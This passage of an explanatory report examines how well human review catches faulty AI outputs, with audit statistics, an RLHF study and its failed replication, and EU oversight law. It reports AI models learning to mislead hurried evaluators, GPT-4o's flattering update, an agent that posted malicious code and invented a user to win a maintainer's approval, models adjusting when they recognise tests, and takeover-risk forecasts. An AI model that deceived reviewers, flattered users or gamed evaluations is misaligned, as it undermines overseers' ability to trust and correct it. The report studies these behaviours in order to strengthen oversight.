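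| | Questions, general preferences | Questions, task ratings | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy hardly changed, though with general preferences it fell by 1.8 points. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the two figures are for the same questions. The share of wrong answers that evaluators caught fell from 53% to 30%, from 59% to 35% and from 70% to 52%. After training, evaluators in the middle column were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

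The evaluators made a real effort. They used their full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds) than on those written before it (540 seconds). The later programs were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test, although it passed 58.3% of the full set.

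### The failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll planned to build on this experiment but found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the software cut each passage to about a tenth of its length. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages and judged that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the shortened ones. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the resulting model picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question, and argued for it.

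They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the gap between reward and accuracy disappeared. When they ran the newer model with the shortened passages, accuracy was barely better than guessing, so the full text accounted for most of the gain.

Wen and colleagues defended the design in a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a second version of the critique. They said that many companies have to shorten texts because long ones need too much computing power. They also said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They did not mention either choice in their paper, which presents the training as standard practice.

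The critique greatly weakens the results for questions, but Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. Their improved model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody has measured how many of those wrong answers people would accept. They also found shortened texts in about a third of the programming problems, but wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect there. The programming result, a rise from 29.6% to 47.9%, is therefore the best evidence of the three, although that model learned from two easy tests and not from people.

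The two studies' findings are more compatible than their titles suggest. Training on approval produced persuasive wrong answers when the source of the approval couldn't see the evidence, and more right answers when it could. A physician who approves replies without opening the patient's record resembles the reward model that couldn't see the evidence. If a developer trains a model on those approvals, the training will mainly reward doses that look right, whether or not they are correct.

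### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Chandna and colleagues accept that the general danger is real and point out that it has already occurred in a public product trained on its users' reactions. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

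Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI judged that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings reward, and it thought the model's memory of earlier conversations had sometimes made the flattery worse.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, but none of the tests that could delay a release measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

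The user trial was a poor check on this update. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal it had just added to training. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will score well in a trial that counts their ratings, however many people take part. The staff testers noticed something because they judged the model by a different standard.

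The testers' doubts were a good reason to delay the release and investigate, but their success doesn't show that a company should always side with its testers. OpenAI does not report how often testers have had similar doubts about versions that turned out to be fine. These testers also couldn't say what was wrong, since several were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI has since promised to let such doubts block a release even when the trial results look good, and to test for flattery before each release.

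### Can training reward correctness instead?

Developers can reward correctness as well as approval, which they can check by running a program or comparing an answer with a known solution. OpenAI lists correctness among the signals it already uses.

Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the models only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Accuracy rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than it had under the approval-based rewards. This comparison used 160 of the 250 questions. The model's arguments stayed unconvincing because nothing in the training rewarded a good explanation, so evaluators often answered that they were unsure. A model trained this way could therefore be more accurate but harder for a person to approve with confidence.

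The check also has to be thorough. The misleading programs came from training that rewarded passing two easy tests, which a computer can verify. Evaluators' verdicts on programs correlated more closely with that two-test score (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49), so a weak automatic test can miss much the same errors as a hurried person.

An imperfect check can still help if its errors differ from the reviewers'. Suppose quality and shared bias each have a standard deviation of one point across outputs, and developers pick whichever of 100 outputs has the highest average rating from a very large panel. That output can be expected to be about 1.8 points above average in both quality and bias. If developers add to the panel's rating the score from an automatic check whose errors are as large as the reviewers' bias but unrelated to it, the expected quality of the chosen output rises to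 about 2.0 and its bias falls to about 1.0. Adding more reviewers with the same bias would not produce this improvement.

Rewarding correctness protects best against faults that software can check, such as a wrong dose. Reviewers still have to find other faults, such as a missing warning or unjustified reassurance.

### Do authors do the same to referees?

A defender of the comparison with peer review could answer that authors also learn to please referees. They have reason to, since referees tend to find fewer errors when they like the results. The formula also applies to conferences, which accept partly the best papers and partly the ones that best suit the referees' tastes.

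The main difference is the number of verdicts. A researcher who submits five papers a year and gets four reviews of each receives 20 verdicts. The general reward model in the experiment by Wen and colleagues learned from 38,716 comparisons, and that researcher would need more than 1,900 years to receive as many verdicts. Once trained, the reward model can also score any number of new answers, while an author can't submit a thousand versions of a paper to the same referee.

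This exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because authors also learn from supervisors and colleagues, and a whole field accumulates hundreds of thousands of reviews. Over decades, a field could develop habits that please referees without improving the science. But those habits spread slowly and unevenly, and referees, who are mostly authors themselves, have time to recognise them. A model's new habit appears in all its drafts on the day of the update. Peer review may be losing the advantage of slower spread as more authors write with models trained on human approval.

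### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human feedback and joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026, made a much graver version of the argument in lectures in Toronto that November. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called the method a temporary band-aid because it rewards a model for scoring highly and not for helping people. Christiano's example was a safety test in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a software project and invented a user to persuade the project's maintainer, who was in effect the final check, to accept it. However, the example doesn't show that training on human ratings caused the behaviour.

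Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano sees a high risk of AI systems taking control from people within three years, and put the risk over the next year at about 10%. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models but gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling far more capable ones.

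Critics have disputed the forecast more than the argument about rewards. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) that he disagrees with Christiano mainly about whether AI will rapidly speed up its own development. Erdil thinks this has a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, had already rejected predictions of imminent extinction two months before the lectures, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). Neither objection gives an organisation a reason to trust approvals more, because a model that is nowhere near able to take over the world can still learn to get a wrong dose past a tired physician.

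### Keeping some reviewers and tests out of training

An organisation that never trains a model can still select for approval on a small scale, for example by trying ten prompts and keeping the one whose drafts reviewers approve most often. The model's supplier may also be training on the ratings and edits that staff send back, so it is worth checking whether the contract allows that.

The usual protection is a separate group of reviewers whose verdicts never influence the model or the choice of prompt. This doesn't remove any bias they share with the ordinary reviewers. In the example with equal variances, a new reviewer with the same bias would rate the three-point output two points above average, which removes the luck but still gives the output credit for one point of bias. The evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues also had not supplied the ratings behind the rewards, yet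 they accepted more wrong answers. The separate group should therefore have what the ordinary reviewers lack, such as more time, the full patient record and a specialist to consult.

Such a group also loses its independence with use. If the organisation keeps adjusting a model until the group is satisfied, it begins to select for that group's approval. It can delay this by withholding details of the faults the group finds from whoever adjusts the model, replacing test items regularly, and reserving one set of items for the final release decision.

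After each model update, the organisation should measure the catch rate again. It can give the old and new versions the same requests, plant the same errors in both sets of drafts, and assign the drafts to reviewers at random without telling them which version produced each one. About 70 verdicts on faulty drafts from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 59% to 35%, at the 5% significance level.

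Planted errors may make review look more reliable than it is, because the faults that remain after training tend to be the ones reviewers miss. The separate group should also recheck a random sample of approved drafts from each version. If approvals have risen but the recheck finds as many faults as before, the new version has become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

Suppliers don't always announce their updates clearly. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and admitted that its notes on the April version contained too little information. An organisation can ask its supplier for a version that changes only on an agreed date. If it can't get one, it has to rely on its weekly checks of a random sample to notice a change.

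The test requests should look like ordinary work to the model as well as to the reviewers. In another of the Toronto lectures, Christiano said that AI systems can recognise a test and are already adjusting to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Real patient messages, with the names removed, are therefore a better basis for a test than invented ones. When experienced reviewers say a new version seems wrong but can't explain why, the organisation can ask them to mark the drafts that bothered them and use those drafts to write a specific test before the version goes into use.

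## Deciding how much a human sign-off can guarantee

A sign-off shows that someone had the chance to object to an output and didn't. To decide whether that is enough, an organisation first has to decide how many faulty outputs it can accept. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, 200 of them are seriously wrong, and at most 10 of those may get through. Reviewers must then catch at least 95% of the serious errors.

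### Adding reviewers

One reviewer who catches a third of the faults, roughly the rate in the tests with planted errors, lets 133 through. If any one reviewer can stop an output and the reviewers' errors are fully independent, $k$ reviewers let through an average of

$$200 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k$$

Seven reviewers would let through an average of 11.7 bad outputs per batch and eight would let through 7.8, so eight are needed to meet the limit of 10. Even with eight, about one batch in six would exceed the limit by chance. The table assumes that each reviewer also stops 10% of sound outputs and spends five minutes on every output.

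| Reviewers | Faulty outputs released | Sound outputs stopped | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133 | 980 | 833 |
| 3 | 59 | 2,656 | 2,500 |
| 8 | 8 | 5,581 | 6,667 |

Eight reviewers would stop 57% of the sound outputs, and only about one in 30 of the outputs they stopped would be faulty. A colleague could recheck everything they stopped, but would have to recognize nearly all the faulty outputs. If the colleague wrongly cleared one in ten of them, 19 would go out in addition to the 8 the reviewers had missed. Eight reviewers who each had a false-alarm rate of 1% would stop only 8% of the sound outputs, though people who object so rarely may also catch fewer faults.

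Adding reviewers doesn't help with faults that they all miss. If every reviewer misses the same 20 of the 200 faults, at least 20 faulty outputs will get through, whether the panel has eight people or 80. An organisation also can't assume that its panel is good enough. To show with 95% confidence that the panel catches more than 95% of faults, it would have to plant at least 59 errors and see the panel catch every one.

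### Facts, reasoning and work beyond the reviewer

The organisation can sort its outputs by what a person can judge and choose a check for each group, instead of adding reviewers.

Many outputs depend on facts that someone can look up, such as a dose, a date or a citation. A database search is a better test of whether a cited work exists than a reader's sense that the title looks right. A person should look into any references the search can't find, and read the others to see whether they support the claims they are cited for. Software can also compare a dose with the patient's record, but it can detect a missing warning only if the organisation has listed the warnings each kind of reply must contain.

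Other outputs contain reasoning that a reviewer can follow, such as a calculation or a short program. The best supplement to human review here is to run the program on many test cases, or to redo the calculation with separate code. The tests should include unusual cases and stay hidden from the model, since a model that learns to pass a few easy tests can still produce faulty programs. The reviewer can then concentrate on what the tests can't cover, such as whether the calculation answers the right question.

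Some work is too difficult for the reviewer to judge, and even experts may be unable to judge it reliably. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Experts supplied the problems and their solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring fields considerably longer. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the 50 final answers right at an average cost of under $3.

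At first Astra seemed to have got several more wrong. When Chandra and colleagues consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and Astra's answer was right in every such case. A reviewer who trusted the expert's solution would have rejected correct answers.

This becomes more likely as models improve. If a model is wrong on 2% of problems and the expert on 6%, and they never err on the same problem, the expert is at fault in three quarters of their disagreements. Checking disagreements also can't reveal a mistake that both made. Two people who work separately will rarely arrive at the same wrong number, but some of the experts used AI tools to solve their problems, so their answers may not have been fully independent of the models'.

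Answer keys can be wrong on a larger scale too. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six published tests. On three of the tests, they examined 152 cases in which the original grading had counted all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts as wrong. The model was at fault in only four, and the other 148 came from faulty questions, reference answers or grading. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because its key listed the same value as $\sqrt{6}P/18$. Automatic checks therefore need testing on correct answers as well as wrong ones.

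### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a *machine-checked proof* can replace most of the reviewer's work. A person or a model writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program verifies that every step follows from the ones before it. The reviewer no longer has to follow the argument, but still has to check that it proves the right statement.

Chandra and colleagues give the example of the "dying percolation conjecture", which AI agents solved and which now has a proof in Lean. It concerns an infinite grid in which each link between neighbouring points is open with the same probability. Above a critical probability, the open links form an infinite connected cluster. The conjecture is that no such cluster exists at exactly the critical probability in any grid of two or more dimensions.

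A reviewer has to confirm that the Lean statement covers all those dimensions and defines the cluster and the critical probability as mathematicians do. A proof for two dimensions alone would also pass the program's check, but mathematicians settled that case decades ago. The reviewer should also check that the proof doesn't rely on unproved assumptions.

Software developers can use the same method and face the same problem. If they prove only that a program never recommends more than the maximum dose, a program that never recommends any dose would also satisfy the proof's requirement. Someone who understands the treatment has to decide what the program must do as well as what it must not do. Formal proof is also impossible for requirements that nobody can state exactly, such as reassuring a patient without dismissing the symptoms.

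### Sampling audits and limited release

A *sampling audit* is a thorough check of a random selection of released outputs, done to find faults that the ordinary check missed. If one reviewer checks the 10,000 outputs, about 1.5% of those released will have faults, and an audit of 200 will have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty output.

A small audit can quickly reveal a bad human check, but showing that the organisation has met its limit takes a much larger and more accurate one. To be 95% confident that at most 10 of 10,000 released outputs are faulty, auditors would have to check about 2,400 and find no faults. They would also have to miss almost no faults in the outputs they checked.

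If no adequate check exists, the organisation can release a few outputs first and keep the ability to withdraw them. This works for a program that engineers can roll back, if its faults show up in use. It doesn't work for a reply that tells a patient to take a dangerous dose, because withdrawing the reply won't undo the harm.

The table covers the organisation's 200 faults. The split between groups and the results of each check are invented, so a real organisation would have to measure its own.

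| Kind of output | Outputs | Faulty | Faults left by one reviewer | Faults left by a better check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts a person can look up | 6,000 | 120 | 72 | 3, after automatic lookup and review |
| Reasoning a person can follow | 3,500 | 60 | 42 | 6, after thorough tests and review |
| Work beyond the reviewer's ability | 500 | 20 | 19 | None, if the organisation withholds it |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 133 | 9 |

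The plan meets the limit on average, but only because the organisation withholds the 500 outputs that its reviewers can't judge. Those outputs contain twice as many faults as the organisation can accept in the whole batch, so a reviewer's signature isn't enough to justify releasing them.

It expects nine faults from the other groups, which leaves room for one more. Since 4% of the difficult outputs are faulty, it could release about 25 of them where a mistake would be visible and reversible. If those 25 caused no trouble, that would be weak evidence that the rest were safe, because even with a 4% fault rate there is a 36% chance that none of the 25 is faulty.

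The plan has little margin. If automatic lookup and review catch 95% of the factual faults instead of 97.5%, six remain instead of three, and the total rises to 12. An organisation that needs to stay within the limit in nearly every batch should aim for a total of about six per batch on average, which would mean withholding more outputs or improving the tests.

### What human decisions add

The best evidence for human review in this setting comes from *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* by Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out social-science studies on four datasets, from choosing a question to drafting the paper. In 100 runs, AI agents did everything. In another 100, fixed code prepared the data and calculated the results, and a researcher had to approve the question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and publication. The researcher made the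 first two decisions before seeing the results, so a welcome finding couldn't influence either decision.

Three experts then assessed every run and found at least one critical failure in 72% of those without human decisions and 16% of those with them. The gap was widest for population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where the failure rate fell from 88% to 16%. Fabrications such as made-up references were the main problem in 21 of the runs without human decisions and three of the runs with them. A citation lookup might have caught some of those three.

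The fall in the failure rate from 72% to 16% exaggerates how much sounder the research became. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the researcher found a serious flaw and refused to publish. That makes sense for a check meant to stop bad work, but a researcher who refused everything would have had a failure rate of zero. The published tables don't separate justified refusals from approved papers, so readers can't tell from them how much sound work the researcher stopped.

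The experts also rated the causal reasoning separately. Supervision roughly halved the share of runs that failed on that criterion, from 69% to 35%. The supervised figure is higher than the overall failure rate of 16%, presumably because the researcher had refused to publish many of the runs with weak reasoning.

The main experiment introduced human decisions and fixed code together. To separate their effects, Zhu and colleagues ran a further 80 studies on two of the datasets. These are the numbers that failed:

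| | With human decisions | Without human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Code written by the AI | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Both changes seem to help. Overall, failures fell from 23 in 40 to 11 in 40 with fixed code, and from 21 in 40 to 13 in 40 with human decisions. Only the first difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, so the experiment is stronger evidence for handing calculations to fixed code than for human approval. A larger experiment might confirm both.

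One of the refusals shows that a person can contribute by deciding that a known flaw is fatal. The AI had proposed to measure how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation, by comparing rural residents with urban ones. That comparison works only if the two groups were following similar trends before the scheme began, and a statistical test showed that they weren't. In early drafts, the AI played the problem down and tried to work around it. Later rounds of AI review treated it as more serious, and the researcher finally refused to publish.

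### Accountability and the right to object

Two other arguments for human review don't depend on the catch rate. A named person can explain a decision and face consequences for it, and people affected by the decision can appeal to someone who can consider facts the system never received.

In recruitment, for example, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes software that reads applications, scores them and draws up a shortlist. Human resources staff still make the final decision, for accountability and to comply with the law. The European Union's AI Act also gives people subject to high-risk systems a right to an explanation.

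A recruiter who sees only the shortlist can't notice a good applicant the software rejected. The rejected applicant is more likely to object, so the organisation needs an appeal process in which someone can read the whole application and reverse the decision. Appeals can't replace a check before release, because they come after the decision and depend on people realising something went wrong. A patient who receives a plausible but wrong dose may never know to complain.

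A signature doesn't guarantee accountability either. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* that organisations shouldn't use a human reviewer to deflect responsibility for a system's decisions. Reviewers may lack the power to change anything, or may be afraid of overruling a system that turns out to be right.

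When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the algorithm was used. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) advises treating a system as though it makes decisions by itself if staff rely heavily on its recommendations. In the worked example, that means starting with 200 faulty outputs and subtracting only those removed by checks whose effect has been measured.

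### Laws that rely on human oversight

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) writes that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard for government use of AI in the United States. In the best-known critique of such rules, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and found that people can't reliably do the oversight the policies expect of them. Green also found that the policies still make flawed algorithms seem acceptable, which lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

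Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that any human oversight they plan will work. The public would then review the justification, and an agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. This process also depends on human judgement, but people would judge a system once, with time and evidence, instead of thousands of its outputs in a hurry.

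The low catch rates in tests with planted errors support Green's first point. The social-science experiment doesn't contradict it, since the researcher made three important decisions per study and could rely on fixed code and statistical tests. An agency that could show similar results for its own reviewers would provide the kind of evidence Green asks for.

*Article 14* of the AI Act is the most prominent law of this type. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as recruitment software, so many final checks on everyday drafts fall outside it. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

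- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two people can still make the same mistake, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that this check or any other must catch.

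Article 14 describes automation bias as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". It requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware of that tendency. Awareness may not be enough, since faulty advice misled even physicians trained to evaluate AI output critically. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce and that the law's focus on providers neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. For example, an employer can undo the effect of a provider's warnings by giving reviewers 36 seconds per draft.

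Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new dates for it in July 2026. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI covered by EU product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

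### Limiting what reviewers receive

Article 14 also doesn't say how reviewers should keep up if their workload keeps growing. Naito argues that hiring can't solve this for long. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers only delays overload by 2.6 years. In December 2025, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November.

Naito proposes limiting the flow of work without judging its content. Software would count features that make a submission slow to review, such as its length, its references and, for patents, its claims. It would divide each count by the median for past submissions in the field and multiply the ratios, ignoring any below 1. With equal weights, a patent application with twice the usual number of claims and twice the usual length would score 4.

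Short submissions from verified people would go straight into the queue, up to a personal allowance. Longer or additional ones would face an extra wait rather than a fee, so that wealthy submitters couldn't buy more reviews. Reviewers would work a fixed number of hours and carry over whatever they hadn't finished.

The software doesn't judge whether claims are true, so it can't make that mistake. But no one has tested whether the score measures reviewing time, and submitters could learn to game it. In Naito's simulations, which use assumed figures, the scheme delays overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone, but most show no such advantage if the scheme's effect fades within about six years. The backlog can also keep growing, which delays decisions for everyone.

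Reviewers may miss faults even when they have enough time, as the *BMJ* trial showed. A limit on volume therefore has to be combined with better checks.

Naito's scheme is for journals, courts and patent offices, which can't control how much other people send them. An organisation that runs its own model can produce less. If its reviewers have 400 hours and need five minutes for each output, it should ask the model for no more than 4,800 outputs.
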